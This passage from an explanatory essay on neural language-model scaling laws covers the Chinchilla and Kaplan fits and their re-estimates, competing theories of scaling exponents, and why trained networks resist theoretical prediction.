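where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because text is partly unpredictable. $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss of the best possible model with $N$ parameters, and $B/D^\beta$ is the further loss from training on only $D$ tokens for a limited number of steps. Known results for simpler problems suggested exponents of 1/2 for both terms. The fit gave about 0.34 and 0.28, so theory motivated the form of the law but didn't supply its numbers.

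Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took about the same compute to train as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The table gives the loss that the law assigns to each model, in nats per token. The original constants are $E=1.6934$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.3392$ and $\beta=0.2849$. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read the data for 240 of the runs off a published graph, re-estimated the constants and got $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$, $B=2085.43$, $\alpha=0.3478$ and $\beta=0.3658$.

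| | Gopher, original | Chinchilla, original | Gopher, re-estimate | Chinchilla, re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| $A/N^\alpha$ | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| $B/D^\beta$ | 0.221 | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.967 | 1.921 | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Both versions predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests. But they imply different ways to divide compute, which is roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, between size and data. If a developer makes a model 1% larger and cuts its data by 1%, compute stays the same, the size term falls by $\alpha$ percent and the data term rises by $\beta$ percent. At the best split these changes cancel, so $\alpha$ times the size term equals $\beta$ times the data term. For Chinchilla, the re-estimated constants make both products about 0.028, so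 its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is close to ideal. The original constants make them 0.029 and 0.041, so the best split would use more data, about 70 tokens per parameter. That is inconsistent with the results of two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and with the ratio they chose for Chinchilla.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that stopped too early. The program's error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. A change in $\beta$ can largely offset a change in $B$, so the constants are less certain than the fitted curve. Even in the corrected fit, the standard error of $B$ is more than half of $B$.

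With the re-estimated constants and the best split of compute between model size and data, the part of the loss above $E$ falls as compute to the power $-0.18$, so using ten times the compute reduces that part by about a third.

### The missing constant in the first laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had fitted pure power laws, without the constant $E$. Their exponents were 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, much lower than the later ones. Omitting the constant can explain much of this difference. With the re-estimated constants and unlimited data, the loss falls from 2.61 at 100 million parameters to 2.17 at a billion. A pure power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.08, whereas the formula's parameter exponent is 0.35.

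Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models. Under their law, ten times the compute is best spent on a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the learning-rate schedule, which had the same length in every run. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate has not finished decaying, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. Treating that loss as the result of a shorter run makes training on less data look worse than it is, which distorted the comparison between model size and data.

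### How well the laws extrapolate

Current laws account for more of the choices developers make. *InfoLaw* (2026) includes the quality of the training data and how often the data are repeated, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers models trained several times on the same data. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies a scaling law to models of particle-physics data. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses the Chinchilla runs to compare a power law with a surface that allows some curvature on logarithmic axes.

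| Test | Runs used for the fit | Runs predicted | Error in the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predict before you train* | Up to $3\times10^{18}$ operations | Five later models, with up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| *InfoLaw* | Smaller models, other data mixtures | New mixtures, models of up to 7 billion parameters | 0.15% on average, 0.96% at most |
| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | 221 models of up to 4 billion parameters | 24 larger models | 1.34% on average for the power law, 0.79% for the curved surface |
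| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | Models of 14 and 30 million parameters | Models of 60 to 600 million parameters | About 8% (root mean square) |

For models trained with low-precision numbers, *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) reports that an existing law predicted held-out runs with average errors between 0.08% and 0.39%.

A 1% error in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because most of the loss is irreducible. At Chinchilla's scale, 1% of the loss is 0.02 nats, and under the re-estimated law, reducing the loss by that much takes about twice the compute. Predictions that are off by a few tenths of a percent are accurate enough to guide a large training run, but an 8% error is too large, since it is several times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

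Forecasts also get less certain the further they extrapolate, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If the estimated exponent for compute is off by 0.02, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 10% at 100 times the compute and 20% at 10,000 times. The curve may also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that small and large models implied different trends, and the curved surface's lower error on their runs is consistent with that. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a formula that allows several breaks between regimes, and reports considerably more accurate extrapolations.

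*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more sceptical. It cites a 2025 survey which found that published estimates were hard to reproduce and that laws built from small models were unreliable. The successes in the table are consistent with this, because each came from a team that controlled the architecture, data and training settings of its whole model family, and a law fitted to one family may not hold for another.

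### Exponents from the shape of the data

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described orbits accurately decades before Newton derived those laws from gravity. The equivalent step for scaling laws would be to calculate their exponents from something researchers can measure without training the family of models.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that a photograph may consist of thousands of numbers while the features that matter for a task vary in only $d$ independent ways. The data then lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, or manifold. Divide it into small cubes of side $s$, which takes about $s^{-d}$ cubes, and let a model with $N$ parameters handle about $N$ of them, so that $s=N^{-1/d}$. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and a linear piece misses a smooth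 curve by an amount proportional to $s^2$. Squaring the error gives

$$L\propto s^4=N^{-4/d}.$$

The logarithmic loss behaves the same way, because its excess over the minimum is quadratic in small errors. If the function has a simpler structure than a generic one, the loss can fall faster, so $4/d$ is a lower limit on the exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan estimated $d$ by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours in a network's last hidden layer. In a plane, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points, but in ten dimensions this is true for only one in a thousand. For data from randomly generated teacher networks, the estimated dimension matched $4/\alpha$ closely. For GPT-type language models, $4/\alpha$ was about 53 and the estimated dimension was at least 90, which is consistent with the limit but predicts the exponent poorly.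 The later exponent of 0.34 would widen the gap, since it makes $4/\alpha$ about 12.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data, because the distance from a new input to the nearest of $D$ training examples also shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. They then derived the exponent for models with fixed features, including networks in lazy training. Split the target function into the kernel's independent components, and suppose the $i$-th has size $i^{-(1+a)}$. A model with $P$ features captures roughly the $P$ largest components and misses

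$$\sum_{i>P} i^{-(1+a)}\approx \frac{P^{-a}}{a}.$$

The exponent is therefore $a$, and it is the same for data. For a smooth kernel on a $d$-dimensional manifold, $a$ is proportional to $1/d$, so the two theories agree in this setting. Linear models with random features on MNIST followed the predicted curves. For ordinary image networks, the relation between exponent and dimension was less clear, although changing the images or adding noise to them strongly changed the exponents. Like other kernel results, this derivation leaves out feature learning.

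Bahri and colleagues also identified a regime in which the exponent doesn't depend on the data. If the model's size is fixed and the data far outnumber its parameters, the loss approaches its limit as $1/D$, because random variation between training sets has a variance proportional to $1/D$. Their experiments confirmed an exponent of 1 for several architectures and datasets.

### Exponents from skills

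*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are needed. As in Zhao's model, many sudden jumps add up to a smooth loss curve. Suppose the $i$-th skill is needed with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count $N$, the skills it lacks contribute a loss proportional to $N^{-a}$. If learning each skill takes a fixed number of examples, $D$ tokens are enough to learn the first $n$ skills, where $n^{1+a}$ is proportional to $D$. The loss from limited data is then proportional to $D^{-a/(1+a)}$.

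Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills. They found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the power law that the measured exponent requires. As another check, the link between the two exponents implies that if $a=0.35$ for size, the exponent for data should be 0.26. The original Chinchilla estimate was close, at 0.28, but the re-estimate is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02.

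*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a model of data that includes manifolds and skills as limiting cases. In this model, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

### Exponents from the architecture

A language model has to represent far more words and concepts than its hidden layers have dimensions, so their representations overlap (superposition). Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this overlap sets the exponent relating loss to model width. When many vectors of length 1 are spread out in $m$ dimensions, the typical inner product between two of them is about $1/\sqrt m$. An active feature adds an error of this size to the readings of others. The squared error is proportional to $1/m$, so doubling the width $m$ halves this part of the loss.

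They tested the argument on a small model that compresses a list of features into $m$ numbers and reconstructs it. By adjusting weight decay, they could make the model store either all features with overlap or only the most frequent ones without overlap. With overlap, the exponent stayed close to 1 for many frequency distributions, though it rose when the frequencies were very unequal. Without overlap, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as in the theory of skills.

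Across four families of public language models, the loss above a constant fell as a power of width $m$, with an exponent of $0.91\pm0.04$ in size. The Chinchilla results imply $0.88\pm0.06$. Both values are about two standard errors below 1. The average squared overlap between the models' output vectors also shrank roughly as $1/m$, but this is weaker evidence because the overlap between random vectors shrinks the same way. Depth grows with width in all these families, so the fits don't isolate the effect of width.

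Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* adds two more terms. If similar layers each make a partly independent error, averaging over $\ell$ layers reduces the squared error as $1/\ell$. When the correct next-token probabilities are sharply peaked, the gradient shrinks as a power law, so the remaining loss falls as training time to the power $-1/3$. The number of parameters $N$ is about $12m^2\ell$, so if width $m$ and depth $\ell$ grow in proportion, $N$ is proportional to $m^3$ and the width and depth terms both scale as $N^{-1/3}$. This exponent is close to the Chinchilla value, and deriving it does not require the statistics of the data.

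A fit to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs gave exponents of $0.98\pm0.08$ for width, $1.2\pm0.3$ for depth and $0.30\pm0.01$ for data. The data exponent is three standard errors below 1/3. Liu attributes the difference to using data as a stand-in for training time. In the Pythia models, where training time could be calculated directly, Liu found exponents near 1/3.

### Exponents from the statistics of language

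*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measurements on a text collection. The first is the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees the previous $n$ tokens, which falls towards a limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is the strength of the correlation between two tokens at distance $n$, which falls as $n^{-\beta}$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the three-term law).

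With $P$ training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations has a size of about $1/\sqrt P$. A model can learn to use a token $n$ places back only if the correlation at that distance stands out from the noise, which requires $n^{-\beta}>P^{-1/2}$. The longest usable distance is therefore $n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within this distance, its loss is about the lowest possible loss for a context of $n^*$ tokens, so

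$$L(P)-L(\infty)\propto (n^*)^{-\gamma}=P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style models on subsets of different sizes, choosing models large enough that only the amount of data limited the loss. The measured ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

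| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest subsets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, eight smallest subsets | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, twelve smallest subsets | 0.149–0.175 | |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much data and lowers the loss by a fifth. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide after rescaling by $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and they did. For a LLaMA-style model, however, the curves matched best with $\beta$ near 0.65 instead of 0.88. That value would raise the predicted exponent to 0.25, but the model's overall loss curve still agreed with 0.185.

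This is the closest match so far between exponents measured in language models and numbers obtained without fitting the scaling curve. But measuring $\gamma$ relies on trained language models, because there are too many possible contexts to count directly. Several architectures gave consistent values, so $\gamma$ seems to be a property of the text. For WikiText, the estimate of $\gamma$ rests on only a few points. The correlations in WikiText also fall at two different rates, and Cagnetta and colleagues use the short-range one. The usable distance in these experiments was a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, where the assumption of fast learning within the usable distance may fail.

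Both $\gamma$ and the measured exponents come from fits of the loss that do not subtract a constant for irreducible loss, so 0.185 and 0.141 are not comparable with the Chinchilla exponents for data.

### Telling the theories apart

A single measured exponent isn't enough to choose between theories that each have an adjustable input. An exponent of 0.34 for model size could come from a 12-dimensional manifold, from skill frequencies or kernel components proportional to $i^{-1.34}$, or from width and depth growing together. Over a limited range, a sum of several power laws also looks much like one power law. To test a theory, researchers have to measure its input separately or change it deliberately. For example, if interference is the cause, increasing a network's width $m$ at constant depth should reduce the relevant part of the loss as $1/m$, whatever the skill frequencies are.

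The sharpest disagreement is about whether the exponents depend on the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changes in data or architectural detail alter only coefficients such as $A$ and $B$, while the exponents stay fixed. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent from the statistics of the text, so in their theory it can differ between collections. They contrast their work with *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which found power laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, although those data had no explicit power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from the statistics of language, but concludes that such derivations probably can't explain the full variety of measured exponents.

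Existing results don't settle whether the exponents depend on the kind of training data. The measured exponents for TinyStories and WikiText differ, but without a separate estimate of the irreducible loss, two curves with the same exponent and different coefficients can appear to have different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same best split between model size and amount of data for web text and for computer code. That split depends only on the ratio of the size and data exponents, so it would stay the same if both changed in proportion.

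A decisive experiment would train one architecture on several text collections with very different values of $\gamma/(2\beta)$, over a wide enough range to estimate the irreducible loss of each. It would also vary the number of distinct tokens separately from the number of training steps, since the two rise together when a model sees its data only once. If the exponent for distinct tokens follows $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and the exponent for training time stays near 1/3, then Cagnetta and colleagues are right about the limit set by data, and Liu is right about the limit set by training time. If the exponent for distinct tokens is the same for every collection, the theory based on language statistics is wrong.

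## Why one whole trained network resists theory

Researchers can use scaling laws to forecast a network's loss before training it, but no theory can predict which function the network will compute. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this. Some are gaps in current mathematics, and others would remain even if those gaps were filled.

### No adequate model of natural data

What a network learns depends on its training data, so a theory of the result needs a mathematical description of the data. Parts of such a description exist. Batterman and Woodward discuss measurements by Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and found that variations in brightness follow a power law from coarse detail to fine. But this statistic involves only pairs of pixels, and random images generated to match it look like clouds. Batterman and Woodward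 argue that telling cats from dogs requires correlations among larger groups of pixels. A 28-by-28 image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels but 15.6 billion groups of four, and nobody has a short formula for how such groups behave in photographs.

Learnable data must have strong structure of some kind. One estimate puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 50. Without further structure, halving the distance from a new image to its nearest training example would take $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as many images.

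In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) proposed the random hierarchy model, a simplified model of the missing structure. A picture of a cat contains a face and a body, the face contains eyes and ears, and these consist of edges. The model represents this kind of hierarchy with symbols. A class label expands into $s$ high-level symbols, each of them expands into $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, which gives an input of $s^L$ symbols. Every symbol has $m$ possible expansions, called synonyms, and one is picked at random each time the symbol appears. The researcher draws the sets of synonyms at random once and then keeps them fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so each input has only one possible label.

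With $n_c$ classes, deep networks learned the task once the number of training examples reached about

$$P^*=n_c\,m^L.$$

With $s=2$, three levels, eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight synonyms per symbol, $P^*$ is 4,096, out of 16.8 million possible inputs. A fourth level would raise the number of possible inputs to about $2.8\times10^{14}$, but $P^*$ only to 32,768. Networks with one hidden layer needed to train on a sizeable share of all possible inputs. Deep networks in lazy training also needed a number of training examples that grew exponentially with input length.

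The formula follows from a counting argument. At a given position, synonyms occur equally often within each class because they stand for the same higher-level symbol, whereas pairs with different meanings usually occur at different rates. With $v$ symbols per level, these rates typically differ from their average by a fraction $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$, which is 35% in the example. A training set of $P$ examples contains each pair about $P/(n_cmv)$ times per class at that position, and a count of $K$ has a relative random error of about $1/\sqrt K$. For 4,096 examples, $K$ is 8 and the error is also 35%. Noise hides the differences between pairs when there are far fewer examples, but more examples make it possible to identify the synonyms.

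Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues tested this argument inside the network by replacing pairs of symbols with their synonyms and measuring how much the values in the hidden layers changed. Around $P^*$, the second layer stopped responding to exchanges of the lowest-level synonyms, and later layers did the same for higher-level ones. When the researchers chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class, the accuracy of deep networks mostly stayed close to chance, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

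If CIFAR-10 had three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, $P^*$ would be between 1,250 and 33,750 images, roughly what modern networks need. But nobody has identified the levels and synonyms of real photographs, and the range is wide, so this agreement is weak support.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide a better test. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) uses the hierarchical model to predict what happens when noise is added to an input and a diffusion model then removes it. At a certain noise level, the class of the result should change abruptly, while its low-level features change gradually. Experiments on images and text confirmed that this transition exists.

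The random hierarchy model is easy to analyse because every input has the same tree shape and no group of symbols has two readings, as *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains. Real sentences break both rules. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) therefore lets each symbol expand into two or three others, so a sentence with three levels has between 8 and 27 symbols. This creates ambiguity, because if "a b" and "a b c" are both valid expansions, an "a b" followed by a "c" looks like the longer one. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such grammars develop, in stages, the calculation that an exact parser would use. In these grammars, every sentence still has the same number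 of levels, and the symbols don't refer to anything.

Perhaps a theory can predict loss curves without a full model of the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predicted the exponent for data from two measured statistics of text, without an artificial grammar. Simon and colleagues ask whether networks learn mainly from a small set of statistics that researchers could identify. But those two statistics can't determine how a language model will answer a question about tax law, and a theory of that answer would need much more information about the text.

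### Layers that learn together

Even complete knowledge of the data would not be enough for a theory of a whole trained network. Every rule that generates the data in the random hierarchy model is known, but the proof by Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues covers only one gradient step in a network with one hidden layer that receives a single group of $s$ symbols. Their results for deep networks come from experiments.

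A deep network is hard to analyse as a whole because each layer learns from inputs that the earlier layers keep changing. The standard solutions for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity, and lazy networks, which do not learn features, split the training equations into separate equations for independent patterns. Nobody has found a comparable simplification for nonlinear networks that learn features.

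Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, and in a talk based on the essay, approaches the problem as a physicist would. The talk writes the trained network as a series around its starting weights $\theta$, shown here for a single weight:

$$f(x;\theta^\star)=f(x;\theta)+(\theta^\star-\theta)\frac{df}{d\theta}+\tfrac12(\theta^\star-\theta)^2\frac{d^2f}{d\theta^2}+\dots$$

The series has infinitely many terms. Each derivative is a random function because $\theta$ is random, and the derivatives depend on one another. The final weights $\theta^\star$ depend on all the derivatives, the data and the learning algorithm. In the lazy infinite-width limit, which has no feature learning, only the first two terms matter, those two terms are independent, and $\theta^\star$ has an explicit formula.

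Roberts, Yaida and Boris Hanin restore some feature learning through corrections whose size depends on the ratio of depth to width. The first correction may be enough for ten layers of width 1,000, where the ratio is 0.01, but the expansion is no longer reliable for 100 layers of width 100, where the ratio is 1. Roberts's stated goal is a distribution over trained networks, so even a perfect calculation would not identify the particular network a developer has.

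Theorists have solved some cases with both nonlinearity and feature learning. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla analysed a student network that learns from a teacher network. Suppose the student has five hidden neurons, the teacher has three, and each input consists of 1,000 independent normally distributed numbers. The student has 5,000 weights in its first layer, but if the output weights are fixed, its error depends on them only through 15 inner products among the student's weight vectors and 15 between student and teacher. When inputs contain many numbers, these 30 inner products obey equations that don't involve the individual weights, so theorists can follow training without tracking all 5,000.

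This works because weighted sums of the inputs are jointly normal, which isn't generally true of photographs. Simon and colleagues list many other solved cases, including networks with quadratic activations and networks that learn modular arithmetic. They conclude that each captures only part of nonlinear learning and that no unified framework has emerged.

### Equal scores, different networks

Two training runs that differ only in their random numbers end with different weights. In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen measured how differently the resulting networks can behave. They trained the pretrained language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs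 such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

This would hardly have shown up in the ordinary test score. If such sentences made up one in 1,000 test examples, improving from 0% to 66% on them would raise the overall score by 0.07 percentage points.

Later that year, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers, medical imaging and other applications. Among 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seed, accuracy on the ordinary test set had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was more than 2 points.

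They illustrated the cause with a standard model of epidemics, in which early growth in cases depends only on the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Daily infection and recovery rates of 0.4 and 0.2 give the same early growth as rates of 0.3 and 0.1, but infections peak at 15% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second. Testing more people in the first weeks wouldn't show which pair of rates is correct.

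These experiments used models that are now old and small. PolyPythias, a 2025 project, repeated the full pretraining of language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each. Training was highly consistent across seeds apart from a few outlying runs, so random variation doesn't affect everything researchers measure.

Chance in training may matter most for abilities that a network either acquires or fails to acquire. Rosie Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that some sudden jumps in ability with model size come from chance. They trained small transformers many times on artificial tasks and tested them on longer inputs than those used in training. The scores fell into two groups, and the share of runs in the better group changed gradually with size. Zhao and colleagues reported related effects in language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice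 test of general knowledge.

Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and an unsuccessful one 10%, and that the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 80% as the model grows. The average score then rises smoothly from 26% to 74%, but a developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump from 10% to 90%.

Theory may still be useful even though individual networks vary, because the probability that a network gains an ability may follow a simple law. Such a law would help someone plan a training run. Once the run is over, however, a test will show whether the network has the ability.

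### Predicting abilities from loss

Researchers disagree about how well the loss predicts abilities even when seeds make little difference. Three-digit addition was an early example of an apparent jump in ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports the accuracies in the second column below. The third column assumes that answers have four digits and that the model gets each digit right independently.

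| Parameters | Sums fully correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy per digit rises without a jump. Critics of the idea of sudden abilities made this kind of argument, but Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether it applies generally. The jump in correct sums also still matters to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

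In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined existing data on 46 tasks to see how often performance follows a predictable trend as the loss falls. Performance did so in 39% of cases. On other tasks, it got worse with scale, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly minor changes to the experimental set-up, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern.

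Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple gave a more optimistic answer later in 2025. They predicted accuracy directly from compute, using models with up to 17 billion parameters. Earlier forecasts usually predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, so errors in the first stage carried over into the second. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy fitted several popular benchmarks and extrapolated better than the two-stage method.

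The two results are compatible. Lourie and colleagues collected many tasks, including some on which small models do little better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues used established benchmarks and trained a single family of models under controlled conditions. Under those conditions, accuracy on a good benchmark is often predictable. But both methods require researchers to choose a task and test smaller models on it, so neither can predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

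### New inputs and new objectives

When the inputs in use come from a different distribution, the guarantees of statistical learning theory no longer apply, and a low test error can mean very little. If no input is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in testing, then

$$R_{\text{use}}\le C\,R_{\text{test}}.$$

An error rate of 0.1% on the test could therefore become 10% if the difficult inputs are 100 times as common in use. For inputs that never occur in the test distribution, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. The sentences about the doctor and the lawyer show that this can happen in practice.

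Chatbots are even harder to analyse because their inputs depend on the network. Each answer becomes part of the text that the network reads next, and users who discover a weakness can deliberately trigger it again. There is therefore no fixed distribution from which to draw a test set.

The best evidence on the other side comes from John Miller and colleagues. They showed in 2021 that image classifiers with higher accuracy on the usual test set also tend to have higher accuracy on many altered or newly collected test sets, and that the relationship is often nearly linear. On some kinds of altered data, though, the correlation was weak. The correlation is also a trend across models, so it is little help in predicting which inputs a particular classifier will get wrong.

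Later training also changes the objective. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward function scores them. A common version maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big),$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model's answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it.

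Suppose answer A to a question is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A model trained to predict text does best by giving A and B these same probabilities. If the model is then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, its best policy is always to answer A. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed a similar effect. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after training with rewards.

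Theory does have an exact result for the objective above. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^\star(y\,|\,x)\propto\pi_0(y\,|\,x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the example, $\beta=0.1$ raises the probability of answer A from 0.6 to about 0.92. But the formula requires the reward for every possible answer, and real training only approaches the optimum. If the reward function gives an unusual answer too high a reward, the exponential can make that answer very likely. Laws fitted to the loss on ordinary text don't cover these effects.

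### Is there a shorter description?

Even if theorists could calculate everything about a trained network, the answer might be too long to understand. Roberts's essay compares networks with physical systems to show what makes a theory short. If a system has 100 parts and every possible group of parts can interact with its own strength, a theory of the system needs about $10^{30}$ numbers. If only pairs interact, the theory needs 4,950. If the parts form a line and only neighbours interact, it needs 99, and if all neighbours interact with the same strength, it needs one.

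Physicists can learn the laws of nature from a limited number of experiments because those laws have this sort of simplicity, which Roberts calls sparsity. A theory with $10^{30}$ separate strengths would be little more than a list of experimental results.

A trained network has no obvious equivalent. The 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. The best way to find the model's output for a given input is to run it, and the list of weights does little to explain why it gave that output. Roberts concludes that the weights are the wrong variables and that theorists should look for better ones.

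One candidate is the set of correlations between a network's outputs on different training inputs. At infinite width, the correlations for every pair of inputs are enough. The first correction for finite width involves groups of four inputs. With 50,000 training examples, there are more than $10^{17}$ such groups, far more than the number of weights in any network. The rules that generate these correlations are short, but they describe random networks of a given shape, so specifying one particular network requires more information.

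Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, say a system has an emergent property only if a shorter description of the system lets people predict what it does without the small-scale details. A gas has such a description because its molecules are nearly identical and follow simple rules. Krakauer and colleagues call brains, economies and language models "knowledge-in" systems. The environment has shaped their components individually, so there is no reason to assume a simple description exists. These systems can still have simple large-scale properties, but researchers have to find those properties by studying what is inside.

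A language model can't have a very short complete description if it has stored many unrelated facts, which are as hard to compress as random labels. This is a limit in principle, but it need not prevent us from understanding how the model works. A telephone directory is long but easy to understand, because the procedure for using it is simple and separate from the list of numbers. The more serious question is whether a network's procedures can be separated from its stored facts in the same way.

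### Do different networks converge?

If networks trained in different ways ended up with much the same internal representations, theorists could study what they have in common. Simon and colleagues regard this as one of the main reasons for optimism. They cite an experiment in which diffusion models with different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. In deep linear networks, stochastic gradient descent provably makes representations converge.

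Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. To compare two networks, they gave one a set of pictures and the other the captions. For each item they listed its ten nearest neighbours in each network's representation, and then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models were more similar to vision models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, so typically fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. (For 1,000 unrelated items, chance would give a score of about 0.01.)

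According to Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026), cited by Simon and colleagues, the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. Some measures compare the overall geometry of two representations and tend to give larger networks higher scores even when the two are unrelated. With 1,000 pictures and at least 1,000 neurons, for instance, a linear map can turn almost any representation into any other. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled items. Most of the convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but networks still agreed to a significant extent about which items were close neighbours.

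This remaining agreement is evidence that networks pick up some of the same structure from the data, but it doesn't imply that they behave alike. The 100 versions of BERT all started from the same pretrained network, so their representations were identical before the final training, and they still gave very different answers about the doctor and the lawyer.

### Limits in principle and missing work

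Some of these obstacles come from asking for more than the available information can determine. Many functions have the same average loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine what a network can do. If networks trained with different seeds give different answers on rare sentences, no theory can predict those answers from the architecture and the dataset alone. Test results can't rule out errors on inputs unlike any in the test. A network that has memorized random facts can't have a description shorter than those facts. No future theorem will remove these limits, but researchers can often get around them by measuring an ability directly, examining the trained weights, or making an explicit assumption about future inputs.

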